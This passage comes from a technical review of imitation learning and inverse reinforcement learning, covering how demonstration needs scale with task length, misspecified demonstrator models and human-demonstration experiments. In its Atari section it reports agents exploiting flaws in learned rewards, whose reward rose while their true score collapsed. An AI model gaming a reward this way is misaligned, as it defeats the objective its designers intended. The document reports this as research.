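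Length did matter in a task where longer runs required more skill. Foster and colleagues trained a small language model to close a series of brackets in the right order, for example by completing "([" with "])". With a fixed number of demonstrations, the gap grew with H, which here is the number of symbols the model has to add. They attribute this to the expert's policy becoming more complex, because a measure based on the size of the expert network's weights also grew. In a simple driving game with obstacles, both the gap and this measure grew only slightly. The measure is a rough proxy for complexity, but the pattern fits the theorem, in which a more complex policy requires a larger Π.

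The bracket task is more like a multi-stage task than the walking task is, because each open bracket is one more thing to remember and close. Adding sub-tasks can therefore increase the number of demonstrations needed even when adding time steps doesn't.

### Fast rates for IRL

IRL has a similar guarantee that depends on the number of reward features instead of the size of Π. The 1/n rate that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved for the reward weights also holds for behaviour. They compare the probabilities that the learner and the expert assign to whole runs, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. In favourable conditions, this error falls in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of features and n the number of demonstrations. Earlier error bounds for IRL fell only in proportion to 1/√n and contained a factor of H². Cutting the error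 to a tenth takes 10 times as many demonstrations under the new rate, compared with 100 times as many under the old one.

If each sub-task adds one feature to the reward, the number of demonstrations grows in proportion to the number of sub-tasks and doesn't depend on how many steps they take. This requires several conditions:

- The demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational under one of the candidate rewards. If not, the learner only approaches the best match that the features allow.
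- Actions have predictable outcomes. If outcomes are random, a larger number can replace d.
- The total of the features over a run stays bounded as the run gets longer.
- Every combination of weights has some effect on behaviour.
- There are enough demonstrations to begin with.

The last two conditions could be a problem for tasks with stages. The minimum number of demonstrations is inversely proportional to a measure of how strongly behaviour responds to the combination of weights that affects it least. In the chain with leftovers, the person would almost always finish the whole job whether or not they valued clearing out the microwave. The weight on clearing it out barely affects behaviour, so the guarantee might hold only after a very large number of demonstrations. If outcomes are random, the minimum can also contain a factor of H².

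The d/n rate also doesn't apply directly to the return. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator acts partly at random, and in Foster and colleagues' analysis, the imitation gap for such experts can shrink as slowly as √(d/n).

Foster and colleagues obtain the same d/n rate for behaviour cloning if d features describe the policy instead of the reward. IRL therefore needs fewer demonstrations only if the reward is simpler to describe than the policy. Two reward features may be enough to describe someone who wants hot tea and no spills, while a policy has to cover every position of the cup. But the policy may be simpler for someone who walks the same loop around the kitchen out of habit. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's results are purely theoretical, so it isn't known how often the reward is simpler in practice.

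### When no candidate policy matches the expert

The results without a length penalty mostly assume that the learner can represent the expert's policy. Foster and colleagues show that if even the best candidate policy disagrees with the expert in a share ε of steps, the gap between ordinary behaviour cloning and the expert can be on the order of RHε. More demonstrations don't reduce this gap, because none of the candidates matches the expert.

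Task length still matters when the expert can see more than the learner. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained experts that had access to the full state of a simulated walker, dog or humanoid. The learners had to imitate them using only the three most recent observations. The researchers varied the task length H from 50 to 450 steps and scaled the total reward to lie between 0 and 1. Behaviour cloning's loss grew strongly with H, while the loss for the interactive method DAgger grew more weakly.

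Song and colleagues contrast this with the flat results for Walker2d, where the learner could represent the expert's policy. They suggest that misspecification may be a more fundamental cause of the length penalty than a shortage of demonstrations. Their evidence is indirect because it comes from comparing two studies with different tasks and training methods, but their theory shows how misspecification can cause the penalty.

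Suppose a sensor gives a misleading reading with probability δ at each step, and the state changes so randomly that earlier readings don't help. The expert sees the true state and takes a different action in each state. Any learner that relies on the sensor then has a chance on the order of δH of departing from the expert's behaviour at some point in a run of H steps, until this chance levels off at a constant. More demonstrations can't remove this dependence on H, because they don't make the sensor more accurate. If one reading in 1,000 leads to a wrong action, the chance of at least one wrong action is about 26% in 300 steps and 45% in 600.

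The problem is much smaller if actions have predictable outcomes, because the learner can combine several readings. For one interactive method with unlimited data, Song and colleagues limit the loss to the order of

δ + 2H√S·(8δ)^(L/2),

where L is the number of recent observations the learner uses and the maximum return is 1. With 50 states, 300 steps and δ = 0.001, the second term is about 3 for L = 3, which guarantees nothing. For L = 6 it is only 0.002.

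Even with a perfect camera, a tea-making robot's last few images may not show whether the tea is already in the closed microwave. IRL doesn't solve this problem if the final policy sees only those images.

### Small errors in continuous actions

The argument for counting runs with mistakes requires the learner to match the expert's actions exactly in most runs. This is possible if the actions are "left" and "right", but if the action is the angle of a steering wheel, the learner will nearly always be off by a small amount. Then q is close to 1, the limit on the gap is useless, and the actual gap depends on whether small errors die out or grow.

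Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a learner's errors can grow exponentially with the task length H, even in systems that seem forgiving. In their examples, the expert's policy is smooth and deterministic, and the effect of any disturbance dies out exponentially, both under the expert's control and with no control at all. Yet if the learner's policy is also smooth and deterministic, its error when it acts can be exponentially larger than its error on the expert's data.

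The proof uses two systems that the learner can't distinguish using the demonstrations. They are like two trolleys that respond differently to steering. Both drift back to the centre line if left alone. Each has an expert whose corrections keep it steady, but the same corrections would make the other trolley swerve more and more. A learner that never steers would be safe on both but wouldn't be imitating the expert, while a learner that imitates the expert's corrections will destabilise one of the trolleys.

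If an error grows by 5% per step, it becomes about 2.3 million times as large after 300 steps, which turns a micrometre into more than two metres. Halving the initial error lets the robot go only about 14 steps further before it is equally far off course. If halving the error takes twice as many demonstrations, the number required doubles with every 14 extra steps, which is much faster than the H² growth for discrete actions.

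The result covers every algorithm that learns only from recordings, including IRL without practice in the environment. An algorithm with access to the dynamics can avoid the problem in principle, though the computation may be impractical. Standard IRL falls between these two cases because practice can reveal that its policy is unstable.

Exponential growth is also a worst case. Foster and colleagues saw no significant growth in the gap up to 500 steps on Walker2d, which has continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. In a simulation of one of their hard systems, ordinary behaviour cloning drifted badly. Policies that committed to four or eight actions at a time drifted less than those that chose one. A policy that did nothing made larger errors at first,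 but they didn't accumulate, and it eventually beat every learned policy.

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove that committing to long enough sequences of actions prevents errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable on its own. They argue that many robot arms meet this condition, because the policy only chooses target positions and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them. If the system is stable only while the expert controls it, no algorithm that learns from ordinary demonstrations can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case, so the demonstrations have to change.

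## What happens when the demonstrator is not optimal?

Behaviour cloning copies whatever the demonstrator did, well or badly. IRL has to work backwards from what people do to what they want, so it needs a rule that connects the two. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three rules that IRL algorithms use most:

- Exact optimality: π(a|s) > 0 only if no other action in s has a higher value than Q*(s, a).
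- Boltzmann rationality: π(a|s) is proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)/β).
- Maximum causal entropy: π maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗ·[r(s, a) + α·Ent(π)], summed over the steps t.

Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward. Ent(π) is the entropy of the person's choice at that step, and β and α set how random the choices are.

The last two rules are so similar that many papers call both Boltzmann-rational. Under both, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, but they define that value differently. A Boltzmann-rational person in the strict sense chooses a route as if they will never stumble later, so they might carry a full cup along the edge of a staircase. A person who follows the maximum causal entropy rule allows for their own later randomness and prefers a route with more room for error.

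### Slips and biases

Longer demonstrations are less likely to be exactly optimal. If a person makes a random slip at 1% of steps, the chance of completing H steps without a slip is 0.99^H, which is 37% for 100 steps, 5% for 300 and 0.7% for 500. Nearly every demonstration of a 500-step task therefore falls short of exact optimality, even though the person acts correctly at 99% of steps.

A learner that assumes the demonstrator is always optimal has to treat every slip as a deliberate choice. If the person once bumps the cup against the microwave door, bumping it must be as good as anything else they could have done. Extra demonstrations eventually make this learner's result worse because they contain more slips. Once every action has appeared in every state, the only rewards that fit the data are those that make all policies equally good, such as zero everywhere.

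The two noisy models allow for some slips, and more data can average them out. If three recordings pass through the same state, the chance that the person slipped there in at least two of them is 0.03%.

More data can't correct a systematic bias such as short-sightedness. Suppose someone can have a biscuit now or tea 55 steps later. They discount with γ = 0.95, so they take the biscuit unless they like tea at least 17 times as much. If they take the biscuit, a learner that assumes γ = 0.999 will infer that they like tea at most 1.06 times as much. A thousand more recordings would show the same choice and only make the wrong estimate look more certain.

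The possible error grows with the length of the task. If the tea took 110 steps, the person would take the biscuit unless they liked tea 280 times as much, but a learner that saw them take the biscuit would put the value of tea at no more than 1.12 biscuits. In general, the two thresholds differ by a factor of (γ′/γ)^k, where γ′ is the discount factor that the learner assumes, γ is the real one and k is the delay in steps. For a reward 300 steps away, even mistaking 0.99 for 0.995 gives a factor of 4.5.

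### Which mistakes each model can absorb

Skalse and Abate worked out which demonstrators each model can handle if the learner has unlimited data. They used two standards of success. The weaker one requires the learned reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stronger one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

| Learner's model | Demonstrators for whom it finds the right optimal policies | Demonstrators for whom it ranks all policies correctly |
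|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | Only those who use all the optimal actions and no others | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Those whose most common action in each state is an optimal one | Boltzmann-rational people with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy | People who follow the rule with any α, and some others who are hard to describe | People who follow the rule with any α |

The Boltzmann model allows for many more mistakes than assuming exact optimality does. A person can even be wrong more often than right, as long as no single wrong action is more common than the right one. The learner doesn't need to know β, because assuming the wrong value only multiplies every reward by the same positive constant. But the model fails for the short-sighted person, whose most common action is the wrong one.

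None of the three models can guarantee the right optimal policies if the learner has the discount factor or the transition probabilities even slightly wrong. For example, suppose a person's reward function may include a gain of 99 points for opening the microwave door, followed by a loss of 100 points at the next step. If the person has γ = 0.99, these cancel out (99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0), so the person behaves the same way whether or not the reward includes them. With γ = 0.98, they add up to a gain of 1 point, or 1,000 points if both amounts are 1,000 times as large. A learner that assumes γ = 0.98 has to give the same answer with or without these terms in the person's reward, so it must be wrong in at least one of the two cases.

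Real people are unlikely to have rewards like that, and prior knowledge can rule them out. Skalse and Abate point out that if only one transition earns any reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. An example would be a reward of a single point for hot tea, with no penalty for effort.

Even a small mistake in the model can cause a large error in the learned reward, as Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, if they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. An arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can put the learned reward at least 0.5 from the true one. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart, so the learned reward may be no closer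 to the true one than a typical guess.

Their example for transition probabilities is a robot on a grid. On a slippery floor, a robot that tries to move right goes straight right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right, each a third of the time. One reward gives 3 points for moving straight right and none for the diagonals. Another subtracts 3 points for moving straight right and gives 3 for either diagonal. On the slippery floor, both average 1 point for trying to move right, so behaviour there can't distinguish them. On a dry floor, where the robot always moves in the direction it tries to, the first gives 3 points and the second subtracts 3.

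Skalse and Abate also prove that two people can behave almost identically even though their rewards rank policies in nearly opposite orders. This holds for both noisy models and for any other model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward. In the simplest example, one person very slightly likes tea, another very slightly dislikes it, and both act almost at random. Excluding people with such weak preferences doesn't solve the problem, because a reward can contain large amounts that cancel out over a run and hide a weak preference.

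A demonstrator's suboptimality affects how many demonstrations a learner needs even if the learner's model is correct. A finite number of demonstrations only approximates a person's behaviour, so no fixed number can guarantee a good reward for every possible person. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 1/n rate avoids this problem because their error measure gives little weight to mistakes that barely affect behaviour.

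### When a better model gives a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they also start with a worst case. They show that in tasks with continuous actions, a demonstrator can be arbitrarily close to the learner's model in every state and still cause more than half the largest possible error. But this demonstrator has to be biased towards exactly the actions in the recordings, which is unlikely in practice.

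Under two further assumptions, they prove that

expected squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) · D,

where D is the average divergence between the person's real action probabilities and the ones the model predicts, in the states the person visits. Halving D halves the bound. The first assumption is that only one reward fits the person's behaviour best. The second is that the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in the reward's parameters, with c measuring how strongly it curves. Roughly, if raising a parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which this fails.

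They also bound D for a short-sighted person. With slightly rearranged terms, the bound is

D ≤ 2·|A|·R_max·|1/(1−γ′) − 1/(1−γ)|,

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward for one step. The last factor is the difference between the effective horizon that the learner assumes and the person's real one. If the person looks 50 steps ahead and the learner assumes 100, the difference is 50. If they look 500 steps ahead and the learner assumes 1,000, it is 500, so the same relative mistake has a bound ten times as large. For someone with false beliefs about how the environment works, the bound grows with the square of the effective horizon.

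In Hong and colleagues' experiments, more accurate models of the demonstrator led to more accurate inferred rewards. They simulated short-sighted and overconfident people in three grid worlds, where a small reward nearby competed with a larger one further away. They also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players, then inferred rewards using models that ranged from near-optimal play to this policy. The closer the model was to the players' behaviour, the smaller the error in the inferred reward.

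These were easy tests of reward inference, because the learner had to estimate only one number, such as the size of the larger reward or the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate object that the assumption of a single best-fitting reward fails in most real cases. One example is the chain with leftovers. Hong and colleagues' result is more relevant when an engineer already knows what the person cares about and needs only the weights.

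### A known bias can be useful

If the learner knows how a person is biased, the bias can make the person's reward easier to infer. In the chain with leftovers, suppose the person looks only 100 steps ahead, which is the length of one stage. They ignore anything later, so they start a stage only if they value it for its own sake. If they finish all three stages, they must value all three, so one demonstration identifies the reward. The same demonstration from a far-sighted person leaves four candidate rewards.

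The same bias misleads a learner that doesn't know about it. Suppose the short-sighted person takes out the leftovers and then stops. A learner that assumes the person is far-sighted will conclude that they don't care about bringing the guest tea. They might care a lot but not have thought that far ahead.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, in 20 random environments with 64 candidate rewards each. For seven of the eight, some degree of irrationality made the reward easier to infer than perfectly rational behaviour did, if the learner had the right model and enough data. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses. More extreme irrationality often made inference harder.

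In a driving simulation with four candidate rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whichever reward they had, so watching them provided almost none of the information needed to identify the reward. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if their reward put enough weight on speed, and watching them provided about half of that information.

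Chan and colleagues found that using the wrong model of the demonstrator harmed reward inference more than the demonstrator's irrationality did. When they treated people with systematic biases as Boltzmann-rational, the inferred rewards could be worse than the learner's initial guess. In many cases, though, knowing the type of bias but not its strength was enough to beat the Boltzmann model. The learner also did better when it assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness than when it assumed none.

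Ideally, the learner would work out the demonstrator's bias from the demonstrations. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes two studies of this idea. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried learning the bias and the reward in separate steps and met significant practical difficulties. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that learning both at once from the same data, with a preference for simple explanations, always allows useless solutions. For example, someone who makes tea clumsily looks exactly like a perfect planner who wants to make those clumsy movements.

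### Imitating what the expert meant to do

Slips also matter to a learner that needs only good behaviour, if it has to match what the expert would have achieved without them. A theorem from June 2026, in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, shows how expensive this can be. At each step, the expert follows a deterministic policy with probability 1−η, and otherwise takes an action drawn from a noise distribution. Even if the learner knows η and this distribution, the error of a suitably adapted form of behaviour cloning is bounded only by the order of

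(1−η)^−(H+2) · log(|Π|/δ)/N,

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies, δ is the permitted chance of failure and N is the number of demonstrations. Without slips, the first factor is 1. If 1% of actions are slips, it is about 3 for 100 steps, 21 for 300, 155 for 500 and 24,000 for 1,000. The number of demonstrations needed for a given error rises by the same factor. In the worst case, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth in H.

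The factor is almost equal to the average number of runs needed to get one without slips. If the expert can't recover from a slip, only the slip-free runs show how to finish the task, and at 500 steps about one run in 150 is slip-free. If the expert can recover, most recordings still show the later stages, so the problem should be much milder.

The exponential growth comes from trying to do better than the demonstrator actually did. Foster and colleagues' bounds still apply to a learner that only has to match the return the demonstrator achieved, including any mistakes.

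On-policy feedback can remove the exponential growth. As in DAgger, the expert labels the states that the learner reaches. A slip then produces a wrong label but doesn't take the run off course, so the learner can still reach the later stages and get labels for them. If the expert's intended policy is deterministic and slips are rare enough, the number of runs in the bound doesn't depend on H. A 1% slip rate raises this number by at most about 4%. But the expert has to label every step of these runs, so this feedback takes up the expert's time, as demonstrations do.

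The paper also tests this on small neural networks that learn to add 31 numbers modulo 7. The expert wrote out its intermediate steps, and each symbol had a 20% chance of being random until the first error, after which every symbol was random. Behaviour cloning learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions with the expert. An existing on-policy method, in which the learner sampled symbols according to their probabilities, also failed. The paper's method, in which the learner always chose the most probable symbol, reached perfect accuracy. When the expert made no errors, behaviour cloning learned fastest.

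### What the optimality assumption saves

Fewer demonstrations can be enough when the demonstrator is exactly optimal. Rajaraman and colleagues (2021) studied tasks with three states, known transition probabilities and a reward only at the last step. If the expert may behave in any way, the √H/N limit applies. If the expert is optimal, they give an algorithm with a gap on the order of 1/N, regardless of the number of steps H. For a 300-step task, √H is about 17.

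In the corridor with a junction, for example, an optimal expert always heads for the room with the point. So if the robot stays in whichever room it enters, seeing one turn is enough to know which way to go at all the other steps.

The learner can draw this conclusion only because it knows where each turn leads. If it doesn't know the transition probabilities, assuming that the expert is optimal doesn't improve the worst-case bound of SH²/N. The proof of this bound uses a task in which the expert is already optimal, but knowing the right action in one state doesn't help the learner infer the right action in another.

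In these three-state tasks, assuming that the expert is optimal could save more as the number of steps grows. But a longer run also gives the expert more chances to make a mistake, so the assumption is less likely to be true in the tasks where it would help most.

### Learning from several imperfect people

Another approach is to bound how much return people's mistakes lose, instead of modelling how they make them. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) combine one optimal expert with several weaker ones. For each weaker expert i, the learner is given a bound ξ_i on how far that expert's expected return can fall below the optimal expert's from any state. The learner discards every reward in the feasible reward set that would make the gap larger than ξ_i.

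A suboptimal demonstrator with a known limit on lost reward gives information that an optimal expert can't, because that limit bounds how much worse the other actions can be. Suppose a professional barista always carries the cup with two hands, and a trainee who loses at most 0.3 points per run carries it with one. Then carrying it with one hand can't lose more than 0.3 points. If the trainee departs from the barista's actions 30 times per run, the departures lose at most 0.3 points in total, or at most 0.01 each on average (ignoring discounting). A long run with many harmless differences can therefore narrow down the reward considerably.

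A weaker expert adds no information about the reward if it behaves exactly like the optimal one, or if the limit on how far it falls short of optimal is so loose that any reward satisfies it. Poiani and colleagues also show that estimating the smaller set of rewards is statistically harder than estimating the set for a single expert. Additional experts can therefore make the reward less ambiguous without reducing the amount of data needed.

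In May 2026, Kim and colleagues introduced a method that doesn't need an optimal expert. It sets a limit on how suboptimal each demonstrator can be and keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it, and if all the limits are correct, the set contains the true reward.

Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees. One applies when some mixture of the demonstrators' behaviour is close to optimal. The other can apply even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided their combined experience covers enough of the task. For every badly wrong reward, at least one demonstrator's limit must rule it out.

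They tested the second case on a grid of 400 cells with 20 shortcuts. Each simulated demonstrator knew one shortcut and ignored the other 19, and the learner had 100 recorded runs from each. The researchers measured how far the optimal policy under the learned reward fell short of the best possible score. A correct reward would give a shortfall of zero. The shortfall was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with all 20. With the same data, the shortfall for maximum entropy IRL stayed at about 0.55, because the method treats common behaviour as good behaviour and 19 of the 20 demonstrators ignored any given shortcut.

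A constant reward also satisfies every limit. To avoid choosing it, the method picks the reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a policy the engineer knows to be bad, such as acting at random. Other approaches use a ranking of the demonstrations instead of limits, but a ranking wouldn't help much here because the 20 demonstrators were about equally good.

The method still depends on its limits, which are an assumption about the demonstrators. A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward, and one that is too loose excludes very little. When the right limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking the results. Useful limits can be hard to find for long tasks. Suppose a person slips at 1% of steps, earns a point for every step before the first slip and gets nothing afterwards. Over 500 steps, they lose about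 80% of the maximum return on average. A correct limit would have to allow for that loss, and many wrong rewards would also satisfy the limit.

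## What do experiments with human demonstrations of long tasks show?

Most of the experiments on task length used trained agents as experts, including those in which GAIL learned a walking policy from a single demonstration. People pause to think, get tired and do the same task differently each time, so methods that work with demonstrations from trained agents may not work with human ones.

### People and trained agents as demonstrators

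Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents to compare over 50 design choices, such as the size of the discriminator and the form of its reward. They used five simulated walking and running tasks, and three in which a five-fingered robot hand turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. For the door and hammer tasks, they had recordings from both a trained agent and a human operator. Each learner got 11 demonstrations with only every 20th state-action pair kept, so a 200-step recording supplied about ten pairs.

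The table gives the score that the best 10%, 5% and 1% of settings reached by the end of training. A random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1.

| Task and demonstrator | Best 10% | Best 5% | Best 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door, trained agent | 0.72 | 0.91 | 1.04 |
| Door, human | 0.25 | 0.83 | 2.29 |
| Hammer, trained agent | 1.08 | 1.26 | 1.37 |
| Hammer, human | 0.46 | 1.15 | 3.04 |

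Settings that worked were harder to find with human demonstrations than with a trained agent's, and scores at the 10% mark were less than half as high. The best settings scored more than twice as much as the human operator, but this is partly because the operator wasn't trying to maximise the simulator's points. The operator sometimes stopped before the door was fully open, and some of the hammer recordings were probably failures. On the door task, the operator averaged 796 points and the trained agent 2,882, so a relative score of 2.29 is only about 1,900 points. Orsini and colleagues could also pick out the best settings because they knew the true reward, which someone with only recordings would not know.

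Showing the discriminator the actions as well as the states helped when the recordings came from a trained agent, but hiding the actions worked better when they came from humans. Orsini and colleagues suspect this is because the learner's runs always lasted 200 steps while the human runs varied in length, so the learner had to make similar movements at a different speed.

GAIL's original reward, −log D, worked best with human recordings. With a trained agent's recordings, the best reward was log(1−D) − log D, which comes from a related method called AIRL. If the discriminator, D, is perfect, the AIRL reward penalises the learner without limit for entering a state that the expert never visited, while GAIL's penalty stays finite. A learner that can't reproduce a person's pauses exactly will always enter some such states.

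Orsini and colleagues conclude that artificial demonstrations are not a good proxy for human ones, and that algorithms tested only on artificial data may do badly on human data. However, they had human data for only two tasks, and they didn't vary the number of demonstrations or the length of the task. Their results give a reason to doubt that the flat curves for simulated walking apply to human demonstrations, but they don't show what curves human demonstrations would produce.

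Human demonstrations can also cover a task unevenly. *Goal-based Self-Adaptive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (Goal-SAGAIL) for Multi-goal Robotic Manipulation Tasks* (2025) used 200 recordings of a person controlling a simulated hand to rotate a block. The person found the hand difficult to control, and the recordings mostly showed the simpler parts of the task. The recordings sped up learning in the early and middle stages but were of little use later. This study also kept the task length fixed.

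Human demonstrations can be easier to learn from than artificial ones. In *SynthDemo-RL*, Kingetsu, Kurihara and colleagues (2026) trained the same robot model on 50 demonstrations per task from either people or a scripted controller. They used supervised learning, with no inferred reward, on 29 simulated single-stage tasks. The model succeeded in 97.7% of trials after learning from people and 56.7% after learning from the script.

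The script's movements were jerkier than people's, and it pushed the controls to their limits about six times as often. But when Kingetsu and colleagues slowed the script to human speeds on ten of the tasks, success rose only from 55.3% to 60.2%, compared with 97.8% for human data. The way artificial demonstrations are made therefore matters, and results from one kind of artificial expert are weak evidence about another.

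### Long Atari games

Atari games are a common test of reward learning on long tasks because a single run can last thousands of steps. In *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) developed the first version of adversarial IRL that could be applied to Atari games, but it performed well below expert level on every game they evaluated.

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) had more success with T-REX, a method that uses demonstrations ranked from worst to best. T-REX trains a neural network to assign a reward to each screen, so that excerpts from better demonstrations get a higher total than excerpts from worse ones. It then trains a policy on that reward for 50 million frames. It doesn't assume that any of the demonstrators were optimal.

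In one experiment, Brown and colleagues used 12 demonstrations per game from human novices and ranked them by their true scores:

| Game | Best human score | Average human score | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 4,210 | 2,864 | 20,000 |
| Q\*bert | 875 | 440 | 6,869 |
| Space Invaders | 470 | 290 | 1,092 |
| Ms Pacman | 1,360 | 818 | 551 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,600 | 1,275 | 0 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a maze of rooms, collecting keys to open doors and avoiding enemies. T-REX also scored 0 on H.E.R.O., another maze game, in which the player blows up walls and rescues people. The H.E.R.O. demonstrations came from partly trained agents, the best of which scored 13,235, so that failure isn't evidence about human demonstrations.

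Length may not have caused these failures. Brown and colleagues point to the mazes and the need to balance several objectives. In *SPLASH!*, Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) see a problem with long tasks because excerpts from different stages are hard to compare. The experiment can't show whether length was the cause because Brown and colleagues used the same number of demonstrations for every game and never varied the length of a game.

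A policy can score well even when the learned reward is inaccurate. When T-REX learned Q\*bert from artificial demonstrations, the reward it inferred matched the true score poorly. The policy still scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration by learning to lure an enemy off the edge of the board repeatedly.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used a much better human player, an expert game tester who averaged 33,220 points on Montezuma's Revenge. The learner first copies three to nine demonstrations per game. It then learns a reward from 6,800 comparisons between pairs of 1.7-second clips, and from extra pairs in which the expert's clip automatically counts as better than the learner's. In the runs below, a program made the comparisons using the game's true score, so only the demonstrations came from a human. The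 last column gives the scores of a similar learner trained on the true reward.

| Game | Steps per demonstration | Expert's average score | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1,200 | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Private Eye | 2,200 | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,600 | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 5,900 | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| H.E.R.O. | 6,600 | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
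| Seaquest | 8,200 | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |
| Enduro | 8,400 | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Beamrider | 9,700 | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Q\*bert | 15,100 | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |

The number of steps in a demonstration poorly predicts how well the learner did. The learner beat the expert at Enduro, where a demonstration lasts 8,400 steps, but earned only 9% of the expert's score in Montezuma's Revenge, where one lasts 3,600. The games differ in more than length, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of length. In some games, a demonstration is also long because the expert is good at staying alive.

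In Montezuma's Revenge, the learner got only 14% of the expert's score even with the true reward, so the main difficulty was finding a good policy through practice. In H.E.R.O., the learner scored three times as high with the true reward as with the learned one, which suggests that errors in the reward mattered more there. The test gave the true reward an advantage, because the learner using it received it at every step, while the comparisons covered less than 1% of the other learner's experience.

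Ibarz and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations. A fifth of them, typically a single run, was enough to improve scores significantly in the games where demonstrations helped. Half of them worked about as well as the full set. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, a learner with comparisons but no demonstrations made no progress. The first one or two demonstrations therefore mattered a great deal, probably because they showed the learner where to explore, and the next few added little. This may not hold for IRL from demonstrations alone, where the demonstrations must also provide all the information about the reward.

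Policies scored badly in the same hard games when the reward was learned once and then left fixed. Ibarz and colleagues took the finished reward from a successful run and trained a new policy on it. In H.E.R.O., Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the policy exploited flaws in the reward, so its reward rose while its true score collapsed. T-REX also fixes its reward before training the policy, which may partly explain why it failed on two of these games.

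### Robot tasks with several stages

There are few IRL experiments on robot tasks with several stages, and they don't measure how success changes with the number of demonstrations. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) introduced REDS, which learns a reward from videos divided into sub-tasks. When a real robot had to attach one leg to a table, REDS reached an average score of 2.45 with 300 expert demonstrations, while an earlier method without the learned reward scored 1.8 with 500.

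REDS also used 200 recordings of a trained policy and let the robot practise, so the result doesn't show that the learned reward saved 200 demonstrations. Nobody tested REDS with fewer than 300 demonstrations or on a task with more stages.

*Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* (2021) covers longer assemblies, each with four sub-tasks. It used 200 demonstrations of each sub-task, each 200 to 900 steps long, but a program generated them. The number of sub-tasks was large for the field but did not vary.

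Supervised learning offers better data on the number of human demonstrations, though it infers no reward. In *Beyond Policy Patches*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5, a large pretrained model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. In one task, two robot arms each pick up a part and then fit a peg on one part into a socket on the other. In another, the arms clear a table by passing two bowls from one arm to the other and stacking them in a basket.

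Two other papers provide curves for simpler tasks. *FOMI* (2026) fine-tuned the same model on tasks that involve pressing against objects, using demonstrations that people recorded without a robot. *Hand2Robot* (2026) used robot demonstrations of placing a vase, opening a box and inserting toast.

| Task | Demonstrations per task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing against objects | 25, 50, 100 | 42.0%, 59.1%, 78.4% |
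| Vase, box and toast | 20, 40, 60 | 48.3%, 60.0%, 81.7% |
| Table clearing | 100, 150, 300 | 20.0%, 26.7%, 30.0% |
| Two-arm peg insertion | 50, 100, 200, 300 | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% |

More demonstrations clearly helped with the simpler tasks. In table clearing, tripling the number of demonstrations raised successes from 6 to 9 in 30 trials, a difference that could be due to chance. In peg insertion, the robot failed all 30 trials even with 300 demonstrations. A robot with a true success rate of 10% would do that only about 4% of the time, so the real rate was probably very low.

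More demonstrations don't always raise success, even on short tasks. *RoboManipBaselines* (2025) tested three kinds of policy on five simulated tasks and found that success often didn't rise steadily with the number of demonstrations, and sometimes fell. One possible reason is that larger datasets contain more varied movements. How people record demonstrations can matter more than how many they record. In *FOMI*, 25 demonstrations recorded on the robot itself led to 70.5% success, a higher rate than with 50 demonstrations recorded without the robot.

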